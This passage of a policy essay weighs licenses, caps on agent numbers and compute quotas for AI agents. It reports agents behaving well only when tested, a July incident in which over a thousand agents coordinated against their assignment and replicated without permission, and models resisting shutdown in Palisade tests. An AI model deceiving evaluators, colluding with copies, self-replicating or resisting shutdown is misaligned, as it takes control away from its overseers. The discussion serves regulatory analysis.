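Licensing offices usually rely on tests. In *Regulating advanced artificial agents*, Cohen, Kolt and colleagues (2024) argue that tests will fail for long-term planning agents, which choose actions by how well they expect them to serve a distant goal. People who can switch such an agent off are an obstacle to its goal, so it has an incentive to deceive them if it gets the chance. A capable enough agent could behave well whenever it suspected a test, and the office would then learn very little from a pass. Cohen and colleagues therefore conclude that developers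 shouldn't be permitted to build sufficiently capable agents of this type, and that governments should tightly control the resources needed to make them. They would back these limits with mandatory reporting.

The main disagreement is over how much tests can reveal. The July break-in at Hugging Face complicates the case for both sides. OpenAI's agents misbehaved during a test, which exposed the problem but also caused the damage. The agents made little effort to hide their reasoning, since investigators could read their doubts in their notes. Cohen and colleagues worry about agents that would hide it better.

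The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Sanders and Casar unveiled on September 23, 2026, combines a permanent ban on superintelligence with a license for other advanced AI. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a one-page summary from Sanders' office, defines superintelligence as AI that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. The bill would pause the development of other advanced AI until a new federal department had written safety rules. Companies would then have to submit plans before developing a system and get final approval before releasing it to the public, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026).

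Systems with "precursor" traits fall between the banned systems and the licensed ones. According to Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), there are six such traits, and any one of them would make it illegal to develop, possess, fund or deploy a system, even inside the company that made it. They include the ability to automate or greatly accelerate AI research, and to get around restrictions to hack into computers. Roll Call also lists the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, and to modify its own functions.

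Neither outlet includes copying among the traits it describes, and copying isn't in the sponsors' summary. An agent that starts a thousand more instances from the same weights hasn't obviously modified its own functions, because each instance works the same way as the first. A regulator might argue that copying meets the bill's general test for a precursor because it "could lead to" superintelligence, but a court might limit the government to the six listed traits.

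The department would approve systems, and an approved system could apparently run in any number of copies, without the gradual expansion that Crawley and Tanaka advise. This gap is odd, because the sponsors were alarmed partly by more than a thousand agents joining forces. In their press release, they dwell on the July incident and quote one agent's message that "We should obey collective".

Del Schlangen, a critic at Reason, objects instead that the bill would outlaw systems the leading companies already have, since its sponsors say that today's models can automate AI research. Both reckless and intentional violations would be crimes, with prison terms of up to 20 years. Casar has said that the bill would not pause all AI, but Schlangen seems right that a license is of little use to a company whose existing product disqualifies it. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill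 to ban artificial superintelligence*, thought the bill unlikely to pass a Republican-controlled Congress, and in November Casar was discussing a "skinny bill" that would cover only AI that builds better AI.

### A ceiling on measured agency

*Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents* (Boddy and Joseph, 2025) proposes licensing agents by how independently they behave, regardless of their intelligence. It divides this quality, which it calls agency, into three parts. Preference rigidity is how firmly a system sticks to its own ways of doing things across tasks. Independent operation is how far it proceeds on its own assumptions without asking anyone. Goal persistence is how long it keeps finding new ways to pursue a goal after the first ones fail.

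They propose to read these qualities from inside the model. As a model works, each of its layers turns the text into a long list of numbers, h. Researchers would record these numbers while the model behaved more or less persistently, say, and train a simple classifier, called a probe, to tell the cases apart. A second probe would supply a direction, v, along which persistence increases. To turn persistence up or down, software would add a multiple of that direction while the model runs:

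h ← h + αv

The software would keep adjusting α until the reading reached a target between −1 and 1. The scale is set so α = 1 moves the reading by one standard deviation on a reference set of tasks. A regulator could then write a limit into a license, so an agent in a hospital might have to stay below −0.5 for independence, while a research assistant could go higher. Boddy and Joseph also suggest stress tests before release, insurance premiums that rise with agency, and a hard limit above which nobody could develop or deploy an agent.

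This kind of license is attractive because it would address the behavior people fear, and because an agent's internal numbers should be harder for it to fake than its answers. But the design has no results yet, and Boddy and Joseph acknowledge that it still needs empirical validation. It adapts earlier work in which researchers adjusted a chatbot's internal picture of its user, such as the user's age or education, and a model's guess about someone's age is very different from its conduct over a three-day task.

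Even if the probes worked, someone running an open-weight model at home could undo the adjustment. The model is also only part of the agent. Suppose a licensed model scores low on persistence and gives up after two failed attempts. Its owner could write a ten-line program that restarts it five hundred times with the words "try again". The model would still be under its licensed limit, but the agent as a whole would be as persistent as before.

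### Licenses that grow with a good record

An alternative is to approve agents on a small scale and let them expand if nothing goes wrong. Arbel and colleagues briefly suggest that voters could keep AI-run companies in check through a licensing regime that ties each company's size to its record of trustworthiness, but they don't work out the details. Such a regime could, for example, limit a new company to ten agents and a $10,000 budget, then raise both limits tenfold after each year without incident.

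Under a rule like this, the regulator doesn't have to predict how an agent will behave in places where nobody has tried it, which seems very difficult. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) describes an Anthropic agent that ran a vending machine. After a poor first attempt, an improved version did much better in Anthropic's offices. At the Wall Street Journal's headquarters, the same system lost more than $1,000, gave away a PlayStation 5 and ordered live fish. An inspector who had seen it only at Anthropic would probably have approved it.

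The European Union's AI Act is the closest to a general law of this type, since it requires checks on "high-risk" systems before they go on sale. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that the Act assumes a system has clear boundaries when it is deployed and keeps roughly the same risks afterward. An agent that adapts and picks up new tools violates both assumptions. Many agents also don't count as high-risk, and lawmakers have postponed the high-risk requirements to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others.

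A track record has the same weakness that Cohen and colleagues see in tests, which is that an AI could behave well for years and turn harmful once it had enough power. Arbel and colleagues consider this objection to AI-run companies in general. They reply that courts could confiscate the company's assets, that other AI-run companies would have an interest in stopping it, and that an AI with a lawful way to get richer has less to gain from going rogue. These replies have some force against an AI that weighs costs and benefits over many transactions, but little against one that needs to do harm only once. Human owners could cheat more simply, by buying a company with a spotless record and replacing its agents.

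### How Wikipedia licenses its bots

Wikipedia has been licensing autonomous software for roughly two decades. Anyone who wants to run a bot (a program that edits without a person approving each change) on the English-language edition normally has to post a public request describing the task and the expected pace of editing. Members of the Bot Approvals Group, a small committee of experienced volunteers, question the operator, and any other editor can object. If the plan looks sound, a member usually authorizes a trial, often of about 50 edits, and checks the results. Approval covers only the task described, so the operator has to apply again before giving the bot a different task.

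Wikipedia's bot policy has long asked bots to edit about once every ten seconds for routine work and every five seconds for urgent work. Even the slower pace allows 8,640 edits a day, far more than most people could make. The limit mainly gives volunteers time to notice a fault before it spreads.

Editors can notice violations because every edit appears in a public log under an account name. When they spot strange patterns, they complain to the operator, and an administrator can block the account in minutes. No one has to prove that software made the edits, because the policy treats a person who makes careless mass edits at high speed in much the same way.

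The English Wikipedia already counts AI agents that edit on their own as bots, so it needed no new category for them. In March 2026, editors blocked an agent that had been writing articles without approval. The same month, the site barred contributors from using language models to write or rewrite articles, with narrow exceptions for copyediting and translation, which leaves little article writing that an agent could be approved to do.

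The system depends on unusual advantages. Wikipedia can see everything a bot does on its pages and stop it there, while a bank or a town hall sees only the small part of an agent's activity that involves it. Wikipedia's volunteer reviewers also read each application, which they could not do for thousands of new agents a day.

### Expiry dates and agents that restart

Law professor Jonathan Zittrain argued in *The Atlantic* in July 2024 that agents should carry labels and wind down after a set time. Without a time limit, an agent can keep acting after its owner has lost interest or died, as long as there is money to pay for its computing power.

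But it isn't obvious what should expire. Suppose a program wakes up every hour, loads a file of notes, runs an AI model for five minutes, buys or sells something, updates the notes and shuts down. It would never reach a legal limit on how long a process may run, yet over a month its 720 runs would follow one plan, use notes on past mistakes and spend from one account. Loose wording in a statute can leave the same loophole. According to LegisLetter's *S. 2938*, a 2025 Senate bill on testing advanced AI singles out systems that "can operate autonomously for long periods", and the owner of the hourly program could say that his operates for only five minutes.

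A licensing rule could cover a persistent agent by defining it as a series of runs in which each run uses notes, instructions or credentials left by earlier ones, works on the same task for the same principal, and starts without a person deciding that it should. The series would need a license once it went on for longer than, say, seven days. Something like this is implicit in *Position* (2025), which proposes regulating agents by their sequences of autonomous actions, and in how Arbel and colleagues treat shutdown, where the company that holds the property and commitments persists while the instances inside it come and go.

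| Arrangement | Persistent agent? |
|---|---|
| Hourly restarts from saved notes for a month | Yes |
| The same, but with a different company's model each time | Yes, because the notes and the task carry over |
| One agent works for 20 hours on a report and stops | No, it ends within seven days |
| A person opens a chat every morning and pastes in yesterday's notes | No, a person starts each run |
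| The owner clicks "continue" every hour without reading anything | Doubtful |

The last row is the hardest to enforce because a law could require the owner to have reviewed what the agent did, but nobody can easily check whether he was paying attention. Wikipedia judges the pattern of activity regardless of who pressed the button, which would probably work better than asking for proof of review.

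Licensing would also need a rule on successors, because an agent could otherwise hand its notes to a new agent the day before its license expired. If successors inherited the original expiry date, the handover would give them no extra time. The AULA design already applies a similar rule to copies, whose powers can be no broader than their parent's.

The authority could enforce the date without watching anyone's computer. The hourly program has to log in to its trading account at every run, and in the register that Arbel and colleagues describe, each permission can have an expiry date. After that date the permission no longer verifies, so the next run fails. This would not stop an agent that runs on its owner's hardware and only reads public pages or writes posts from throwaway accounts, since it needs no credential that anyone could cancel.

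The definition would also cover many harmless agents, such as one that sorts a pensioner's email every night. Combining it with Bovell's list would limit the license requirement to persistent agents that can spend money or sign contracts.

### Whether licenses protect large companies

Much of the cost of a license is the same for every applicant. If testing and legal fees came to $50,000, a company with 100,000 agents would pay 50 cents for each, and a shopkeeper with five would pay $10,000 for each. Few small businesses would pay that for agents that cost nine cents an hour to run. Limits that rise with a good record favor companies that have had time to build one. Boddy and Joseph's measurements require access to a model's internals, so a start-up that rents its model would depend on the model's developer, which may also be a competitor.

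Some critics also find it suspicious that large AI companies have asked for regulation. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told the US Senate in 2023 that it should create an agency to license the most capable AI. Cappelletti reports that President Trump's resistance to more oversight has put him at odds with Altman, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Elon Musk of xAI. Their companies could benefit from licensing because they could afford the lawyers it would require, but they could still be sincere. Their possible benefit is a reason to read the details of any license they propose, but it doesn't show that licensing is a bad idea. Not every licensing law would suit them, either. Under the Sanders bill, which several employees of AI companies have endorsed, companies that break the law could face what its sponsors call the "corporate death penalty".

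Arbel and colleagues answer the charge that AI-run companies would concentrate wealth by asking, "Compared to what?" Without new rules, the gains from automation may well go to the few companies that develop the technology. Defenders of licensing could make a similar argument, although it shows only that the alternative is bad too. A more practical reply is that licenses could be made easy to get. Wikipedia charges nothing to approve a bot, and hobbyists run many of its bots. Standard licenses for low-risk uses could be issued automatically, as website certificates are.

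The most common suggestion is to exempt small operators, but a company that wanted ten thousand unlicensed agents could divide them among a thousand small firms, and a fraudster may need only five agents, few enough to be exempt anyway. Bovell's exemption for agents that can't spend money or sign contracts is harder to abuse, because dividing up a company doesn't change what each agent can do. Most small users would not need a license under it, but a shopkeeper whose agent pays suppliers would, so the fee would have to be low enough for her to afford.

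## Capping how many agents one person or company may run

A cap limits how many agents an owner may have, for example to fifty per person. Officials can apply it without predicting how any agent will behave, which is the hardest part of licensing. A cap makes most sense if each agent is harmless by itself but large numbers of them cause trouble. Some philosophers expect such trouble if copies of an AI can ever claim an income or a vote. Crawley and Tanaka's model suggests that cooperating agents could cause it sooner.

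A cap on each person or company wouldn't do much to limit the total number of agents. A cap of fifty would still allow 8 billion people to run 400 billion agents. It would limit inequality, because nobody could run ten thousand while a neighbor ran two.

Companies are harder to treat equally than people, because a bakery and a bank would get the same cap if each counted as one principal. A legislature could instead allow, for example, ten agents per employee. A bank at its limit that dismissed half its staff would then have to shut down half its agents. Supporters of a cap might like that, but the bank could get around the rule by hiring people in name only.

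### When every copy has a claim

Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, assume that some future AI systems, which they call digital minds, will be conscious or have interests that matter for their own sake. Software can copy itself as fast as the hardware allows, so a digital population could grow as much in one human lifetime as a human population does over centuries. Many institutions would not survive such growth if they treated each copy as a new person.

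The main example is a basic income. Suppose a country of 10 million people pays each of them $1,000 a month, for a total of $10 billion, and digital minds have an equal right to the money. A cheap agent costs nine cents an hour today, or about $67 a month if it runs around the clock. Anyone could profit by making another copy as long as the payment was higher than that. If the budget stayed the same, copying would stop being profitable only when about 150 million claimants were receiving $67 each, and 140 million of them would be copies. That would cover a copy's running costs but wouldn't be enough for a person to live on. Nobody has shown that today's cheap agents have a right to anything, so the price only gives a sense of scale.

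In *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, Bostrom and Shulman (2023) tentatively claim that once someone can mass-produce minds that reliably support any cause, a democracy must either change the rule of one person, one vote or regulate the creation of such minds.

Shulman and Bostrom test whether such limits would be fair by asking whether people would accept them for human beings. If anyone could make a baby every few minutes by pouring garden waste into a machine, governments would probably step in, perhaps by issuing permits under a quota or requiring parents to post a bond large enough to support the child. If people could duplicate themselves, a constitution might make the original share one vote with all the duplicates, so someone with 999 copies would have a thousandth of a vote, as would each copy.

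If copies must share one vote, there is no political reason to make more of them, even without a limit on their number. A town could likewise count the thousand letters from one resident's agents as one person's opinion. Protecting elections and public comment periods therefore doesn't require a cap, provided officials can tell which letters come from the same person.

The case for a cap is stronger if the copies matter morally. A copy has no say in its creation, so giving it a thousandth of a vote penalizes it for something its creator did. Bostrom and Shulman accept that governments might limit the political power of illegally mass-produced copies, to discourage people from making them. A limit on creation puts the burden on the creator instead. It also has to apply before the copies are made. If a law made an owner cut a thousand existing copies to fifty, the owner would comply by ending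 950 lives, assuming each copy had a life that mattered.

Another reason to regulate creation, according to Bostrom and Shulman, is that companies may not feel toward digital minds what parents usually feel toward children. A company might find one unusually obedient mind and copy it until there was "an enormous exploited underclass" whose members all agreed to the work. They don't think consent is enough protection when the company can choose whom to copy, or design the mind to agree.

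However, neither work argues for keeping the number of digital minds low. On many ethical views, a vast number of happy digital minds would be very good, and a low cap would prevent those lives. Shulman and Bostrom suggest a compromise in which digital minds get 99.99% of all resources and humans get 0.01%. They expect advanced AI to create so much wealth that this would still be an excellent outcome for humans. It would be hard to make this arrangement last when humans are a tiny minority. Among other things, they suggest creating a large majority of digital minds that want to uphold it. People who don't want to depend on the goodwill of such a majority have a reason to prefer a cap, at least until there is a more reliable safeguard.

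*Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)* objects that Shulman and Bostrom conflate two ways digital minds could outweigh humans. A single mind might benefit far more from each resource than a person can, or a great many ordinary minds might outweigh people by their numbers. A cap on the number of agents would not address the first case.

At least at first, large numbers of digital minds seem a likelier problem than individual minds with an enormous capacity for welfare. Caviola and Saad (2025) surveyed 67 people with relevant expertise for *Futures with Digital Minds*. Most doubted that individual minds with more than a thousand times the human capacity for welfare would contribute much to the total within ten years. Their median estimate was that digital minds could together match the welfare capacity of a billion humans within five years of the first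 one. The median estimate of the chance that anyone will have created a conscious computer system was 20% by 2030 and 50% by 2050. Opinions on a moratorium until 2040 were mixed and slightly favorable. Caviola and Saad warn that the sample probably has too many people who already thought the subject important.

If these figures are right, a cap to protect digital minds, or to protect people from those minds' claims, would be a precaution against something that may be decades away. A legislature could more easily pass it before anyone owned a million copies, but would find it hard to justify to a company whose agents only sort invoices.

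### The size at which a group starts to grow

Crawley and Tanaka adapt an idea from ecology, and their argument doesn't depend on whether agents have experiences. In 1932, Warder Allee and Edith Bowen found that goldfish survived longer in a group than alone. In some species, this kind of cooperation creates a critical population size, below which the population dies out and above which it grows.

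Crawley and Tanaka find the same pattern in their model of agents that multiply without permission. Its growth equation is

τ dN/dt = N[κp(N) − μ]

Here τ is the average time one attempt takes. As before, p(N) is the chance that N agents succeed together, κ is the number of agents a success adds per member, and μ is the fraction of members that drops out each period. So the group grows when p(N) exceeds μ/κ.

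Suppose κ is 2 and μ is 0.5, so the threshold is 0.25. If ten agents each have a 10% chance of success, the group gains two agents and loses five per period on average, so it shrinks.

To find out what happens to larger groups, Crawley and Tanaka need a formula for p(N). They treat an attempt as a search through a branching tree of possible steps. They assume that each further level of the search eliminates the same fraction of the remaining failures, and that exploring each further level multiplies the work by the same factor. If going one level deeper takes three times the work and eliminates a tenth of the failures, then tripling the work always eliminates about a tenth of whatever failures remain. They also assume that agents divide the search efficiently, so that twice as many agents do twice as much useful work. Together these assumptions give

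1 − p(N) = (1 − p₀)(N/N₀)^(−β)

where p₀ is the success rate of a group of N₀ agents that someone has tested. The exponent β, which they call the collaboration gain, measures how quickly failures decline as the group grows. In the example of tripling the work, β is about 0.1. Setting p(N) equal to μ/κ gives the critical size:

N_crit = N₀[(1 − p₀)/(1 − μ/κ)]^(1/β)

With ten agents, a 10% success rate and β = 0.1, this is 10 × (0.9/0.75)^10, or about 62. The table shows the model's predictions for groups of different sizes.

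| Agents working together | Chance of joint success | Expected change per period |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | −3 |
| 50 | 23% | −2 |
| 62 | 25% | about 0 |
| 100 | 29% | +7 |
| 1,000 | 43% | +364 |

This is the best argument for a numerical limit. Someone who tested ten or fifty of these agents would see the group shrink and might conclude that it was safe at any size. A license based on examining a single agent would miss the danger too.

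But the right cap changes as models improve. If a better model raises the success rate of ten agents from 10% to 15%, the critical size falls from about 62 to about 35, and a legal limit of fifty agents is no longer safe. Crawley and Tanaka therefore recommend population pacing, in which AI companies re-estimate the critical size for each new generation of models and keep their groups below it.

Nobody can measure the critical size well yet, because it is extremely sensitive to β and the public evidence on β is thin. OpenAI has published success rates for groups of one, four and sixteen agents on SEC-Bench Pro, a test of software security skills, at five levels of reasoning effort. Crawley and Tanaka fitted their formula to these results and got β values from 0.025 to 0.069. In the example above, the critical size would be about 140 agents if β were 0.069 and about 14,700 if it were 0.025.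 A legislature couldn't choose a sensible cap from that range. Each fit rests on three data points, and the test doesn't measure whether agents can add to their own numbers, so Crawley and Tanaka use the fits only to check that the data don't contradict the model.

Different assumptions about teamwork also change the result. If all the agents must report to one coordinator with limited capacity, the benefit of adding agents levels off, and the group may not grow at any size. If members of a large group get in one another's way, there can be two critical sizes. In one of Crawley and Tanaka's examples, groups grow only if they have between about 761 and 2,610 members. A cap that forced a group of 3,000 down to 2,000 would make matters worse by moving it into that range. They note that this happens only if the crowding is unavoidable, and agents that could leave some of their number idle would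 avoid it.

Under the model, a cap per owner also seems to limit the wrong thing, because N counts only agents that pool their work. If a company runs 10,000 agents that can't communicate, each is a group of one. Two companies with forty agents each are both under the critical size of 62, but if all eighty agents can cooperate, they form a group that exceeds it. In July, 1,200 of OpenAI's agents formed such a group although the company had set them to work separately. A rule that kept agents in isolated groups of fifty would fit the theory better than a limit of fifty per company, but the groups would have to stay isolated, which OpenAI's agents did not.

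*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), prepared for the Australian government, reaches a related conclusion about agents on the open internet. When agents from many organizations interact there without a common authority, failures appear at the level of the whole population, and no single organization's controls can address them. One danger it lists is a population of agents that replicates or gains abilities that no principal approved. An organization could obey its own cap and still contribute to such a population.

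Better detection can substitute for limits on group size. If security teams found and shut down 60% of unauthorized agents in each period instead of 50%, the critical size in the example would double, from 62 to about 123. Better detection would help against agents from every source, including owners who ignored the cap. A cap can help only at the start, by keeping an owner from assembling a large enough group, because agents already multiplying without permission would not follow it.

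### What counts as one agent

A cap also requires a way to count agents. In Arbel and colleagues' story about a slow internet connection, the household's Claude assistant and its seventeen copies could count as eighteen agents or as one. The assistant also consults GPT-7 and a group of small Qwen models and works with the Alexa system that runs the house, so the total could be anywhere from one to several dozen.

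Arbel and colleagues would count agents by their goals. Their example is a pair of identical twins, Anna and Betty, whom nobody can tell apart, so Anna gets the blame whenever either of them misbehaves. If Betty doesn't care about Anna, punishing Anna will not deter Betty, and the law has to treat them as two people. But if each twin is happy as long as either of them gets what she wants, punishing one deters neither, so the law has to treat them as one and punish both. By this reasoning, eighteen Claudes that share the goal of speeding up the same connection are a single agent.

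Counting agents by their goals makes sense for deciding whom to punish, but it would work badly for a cap. A thousand copies would count as a thousand agents if they worked against each other but as only one if they cooperated perfectly, even though the cooperating copies are the dangerous ones in Crawley and Tanaka's model.

It would also be hard in practice, because nobody can reliably read an agent's goals from its weights, and two agents may behave alike while pursuing different goals. Some models behave differently depending on whether other copies exist. Arbel and colleagues describe tests by Palisade Research, an AI safety group, in which models that already resisted shutdown resisted more when told that the computer held the only copy of them.

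Philosophers who want to count digital minds have the same difficulty. Shulman and Bostrom note that an exact copy might be a new person or only a second instance of the old one. According to *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026), the philosopher David Chalmers lists several things a person chatting with an AI might be talking to: the model, the hardware running it, the thread of one conversation, or a "virtual instance" that can persist across conversations. If the thread is the right thing to count, one popular model could be millions of potential minds at once. *Where is the Mind?* (2026) also raises the question of whether one mind lasts through a whole conversation. If it doesn't, counting conversations would give too low a number.

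Shiller (2026), in *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds*, avoids most of this by counting relationships. If one model on one group of chips acts as a virtual friend to a hundred people, Shiller counts a hundred digital minds. On that basis there could be hundreds of millions by the early 2030s, and billions by 2050. Shiller also scores each system from one to three on each of five traits, such as stable goals and the ability to learn, and weights it by the square of its total score, so a system that totals 10 counts for about twice as much as one that totals 7. A cap could use weights like these, but officials would then have to assess every agent, which a simple numerical limit was meant to avoid.

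Crawley and Tanaka count a controller and its internal sub-agents as one unit when they act as one system. Copying a model's files or renting another machine doesn't add a unit unless it produces another active system that can help the population grow. This rule suits a theory about populations, but as a legal definition it would leave a large loophole. An owner allowed fifty agents could run fifty controllers with a thousand sub-agents each. The sub-agents would make each unit more capable, which lowers the critical size in the model, but the official count would stay at fifty.

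### Counting one workload six ways

Suppose a travel company uses AI agents to rebook passengers after a storm. A coordinating agent hands out cases to 200 agents. Each of those starts three sub-agents, one to search for flights, one to find hotels and one to check refund rules. The software runs as 25 processes (running programs) on rented machines. The agents use two different models and log in to booking and payment systems with four sets of credentials.

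| What the law counts | The company's total |
|---|---|
| Sessions, each with its own context window | 801 |
| Processes | 25 |
| Identities (sets of credentials) | 4 |
| Models | 2 |
| Systems, with a controller and its sub-agents as one | 1 |
| Principals | 1 |

If the cap were 100 agents, the company would be far over it or well under it, depending on which definition applied. Under any definition, it could also lower its total by rearranging the work.

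A cap on processes would be the easiest to get around, because a programmer could combine the 25 programs into one that did the same work. A cap on identities would do more harm than good, because the agents could share credentials, and the records would then not show which agent had made a payment. Estonia's limit of one agent code per person is a cap on identities.

A cap on simultaneous sessions would be harder to evade. The company could get from 801 sessions to 201 by having each of the 200 agents do its own searching and checking. It could get to 100 by dropping the coordinator and having 100 agents handle two cases each, one after the other. Passengers would wait longer unless the company paid for faster processing. Shulman and Bostrom expect that digital minds could eventually think thousands of times faster than people, and one session that fast could serve many passengers by switching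 between them. A cap on sessions would therefore reward companies for running fewer, faster agents.

Merging sessions can require much more processing. Suppose a case takes 20 steps, each step adds 1,000 tokens to the conversation, and the agent rereads the whole conversation at every step. Ten separate sessions would process about 2.1 million tokens in total. One session that handled the ten cases in a row would process about 20 million, because it would keep rereading the earlier passengers' cases. The company could avoid nearly all of the extra processing by clearing the session's memory after each case.

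A cap on each person or company needs one of these definitions, and it gives the owner another way to evade the limit. The travel company could divide the work among eight subsidiaries with about 100 sessions each, or pay strangers for the use of their names. A law could count companies with the same owner together, as tax law often does, but the use of strangers' names or invented identities is harder to detect.

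With most of these changes, the company would still buy about the same amount of computing power, and some proposals would limit computing power instead of the number of agents.

### The limits that cloud services already set

Some companies already cap agents, although not to protect the public. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, rents out Bedrock AgentCore, a service for running agents. AWS's *Quotas for Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* lists default limits for each customer account, which apply separately in each geographic region where AWS has data centers.

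| Limit per account and region | Default | Will AWS raise it on request? |
|---|---|---|
| Active sessions | 5,000 in two US regions, 2,500 elsewhere | Yes |
| Agents | 1,000 | Yes |
| Identities for agents | 11,000 | Yes |
| New sessions | 25 per second | Yes |
| Hardware for one session | 2 virtual processors, 8 GB of memory | No |

AWS uses "agent" for a program that a customer has set up. Each agent can have up to 1,000 versions and run in many sessions. A customer running one agent in 5,000 sessions would reach the session limit but use only a thousandth of the agent limit. One type of machine also lets up to 20 agents share a session. AWS sets a separate limit for each thing it can count, so it doesn't have to decide what an agent is.

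These limits are too high to affect most customers. At 25 new sessions a second, an account could reach its limit of 5,000 sessions in 200 seconds. Because the limits apply separately in each region, a customer using both of the larger US regions and three others could run 17,500 sessions at once without asking for a higher limit.

AWS sets much lower limits on its MCP Server, a service that agents can connect to. By default, an account may have 180 active sessions in one region, and any user or role within the account may have 90. The per-user limit keeps one employee, or one runaway program, from using up the whole company's allowance. A legal cap could similarly set one limit for a company and a smaller one for each person or department in it.

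According to AWS, the AgentCore limits help keep the service stable and available for all users. AWS can therefore raise them whenever it has enough capacity, and it has already done so. Renascence's *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore quotas rise 5x* reports that the default limit on active sessions went from 1,000 to 5,000 in the two main US regions and from 500 to 2,500 in the others. AI Radar, which summarizes AWS announcements, says customers can now expand without first requesting an increase. AWS earns more when its customers run more agents, so a government that wanted lower limits would have to impose them.

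A cap would be technically fairly easy for one provider to enforce, since AWS already counts each account's sessions and could set a lower limit. Applying one cap across several providers would be harder. A customer who reached the limit at AWS could open an account with another cloud company, and neither company would know about the other's sessions. Providers would have to share records of what each customer was running, or report them to a central office. Even that would miss agents on people's own hardware. It might also miss the largest teams, because a quota for customers doesn't cover agents that a developer like OpenAI runs for itself.

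## Limiting agents through the computing power they use

The travel company that rebooked its passengers could report one agent or 801 without changing the work it did. A compute quota would be harder to get around, because someone has to buy, house and cool the chips the company uses.

### Why chips are easier to count than agents

An advanced AI chip costs tens of thousands of dollars and lasts for years, while an agent may exist for only minutes. The chip also needs special memory, nearly all of which comes from SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron. *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (Li and Bye, 2026) treats the supply of this memory as the limit on how many AI chips the industry can make. A regulator could therefore start with a few factories, rather than with everyone who owns a computer, as a register of agents requires.

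A computing quota also handles fast agents better than a cap on sessions does, because faster agents use up the quota sooner and the company gains little by merging agents.

The quota holder often won't own any chips. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*, cloud partners own nearly all the computing capacity that OpenAI and Anthropic use. Those partners already record how long each customer uses their chips for billing, and the same records could be used to check a quota.

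### From computing power to a number of agents

The number of agents that a quota allows follows from a short formula:

N = C × u / c

Here C is the permitted computing power, usually measured in FLOP/s, the number of basic arithmetic operations a chip can do in a second. Utilization, u, is the share of that rated speed the chips deliver in practice, and c is the computing power one agent uses while it runs.

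Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing, estimated in October 2025 that OpenAI had the equivalent of 480,000 H100 chips for running its models. The H100, an older Nvidia chip used as a common unit, has a rated speed of 1,979 trillion FLOP/s in 8-bit arithmetic, which makes C about 9.5 × 10²⁰ FLOP/s. Epoch put utilization between 5% and 30%, so 10% is a reasonable value to try. It also estimated that GPT-5, OpenAI's main model at the time, needed 100 to 600 billion operations per token. At 300 billion, an agent that writes 20 tokens a second uses 6 trillion FLOP/s, and the formula gives about 16 million agents.

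That is far too many for agents on long tasks, which read much more than they write. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) includes a request type with 25 input tokens for every output token. If the chips process all the input, c is 26 times larger and OpenAI could run only about 600,000 agents.

Agents per chip can also be measured directly. For *First results from AA-AgentPerf* (2026), the testing company Artificial Analysis replayed recorded coding sessions with DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, and added simultaneous agents until the replies became too slow. NVIDIA gives these results for the slowest speed that the test accepts.

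| | H200 (older chip) | GB300 (newer chip) |
|---|---|---|
| Agents per chip | 1.4 | 57.5 |
| Agents per megawatt | 2,600 | 61,400 |

An H200 has the same rated speed as an H100, so 480,000 H200s would run about 670,000 agents. This is close to 600,000 partly by luck, since the test used a different model and let the chips reuse text they had already processed. The measured gap between the H200 and the GB300 may also be too large, because NVIDIA tuned the GB300 for the test, while Artificial Analysis set up the H200 and warns that the older chip may have more room to improve.

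An owner can run more agents without buying more chips. In Epoch's model of the world's stock of the newest Nvidia chips, raising the input per request from 25,000 tokens to 128,000 cuts total output from 6 billion tokens a second to 500 million. A company near its quota could therefore run perhaps twelve times as many agents by shortening the input per request from 128,000 tokens to 25,000.

### How many agents the world's chips could run

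Estimates of the possible agent population range from hundreds of thousands to billions, mainly because they count different things. Epoch's October 2025 estimate was in "digital workers", a unit equal to the work a human employee would do in a day.

Epoch first estimated the output of OpenAI's models at about 19 trillion tokens a day, using both the company's chips and its message traffic. It then converted this output into a number of workers in two ways. People think at around 380 words a minute, or about 240,000 tokens in an eight-hour day, so 19 trillion tokens would equal 80 million workers. But a GPT-5 token may not be worth as much as a token of human thought. In METR's software tests, GPT-5 used between 100,000 and 1 million tokens on work that takes a person an hour, which implies 2.4 to 24 million workers. Epoch combined the two methods into a median of 7 million workers, with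 a range from 400,000 to about 300 million. An older method, which divides computing power by that of a human brain, gives about 100,000.

Epoch stressed that these workers could replace people only on tasks that GPT-5 could do. The estimate also covers only one company, in a period when the world had far fewer chips.

Li and Bye count running sessions instead. They took forecasts of memory shipments from 2025 through 2027, worked out how many GB300-class chips the memory would supply, and multiplied by the number of agents per chip. With DeepSeek V4 Pro, at 57.5 agents per chip, the result is about 1.9 billion agents at once, which implies some 33 million chips. With the most capable models, the same hardware would support only 33 to 171 million agents, according to Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI*. Since agents don't sleep, even the lower figure would supply as many working hours as 140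 million full-time employees, compared with about 100 million knowledge workers in the United States. The comparison covers hours only, and some of the hardware may arrive late because data centers take time to build.

Shiller, who counts relationships with AI systems that have some of the traits of a mind, also made a separate estimate of how many of these systems chips could support, assuming that they run on a small model with 7 billion parameters. If they use 0.01% of the world's AI computing power and growth in chips is moderate, there could be 44 million of them in 2030 and 2.2 billion in 2045. With a share of 0.1% and faster growth, there could be about 500 million in 2030 and 250 billion in 2045. The second estimate for 2045 is more than a hundred times the first, and nobody can check either set of assumptions today.

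Shiller doubts that computing power will be the main constraint, and expects the numbers to depend more on how many such systems people want. If so, a quota would have to be very tight to have any effect. Epoch's May 2026 analysis suggests otherwise for agents in general. It found that token use was growing about tenfold a year, while the capacity to produce tokens grew 3.4 times. When chips are scarce, any quota below the market's total immediately reduces someone's use. By October, Li and Bye thought a glut was also possible, so it is uncertain which case a legislature would face.

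### Why an unchanged quota loosens

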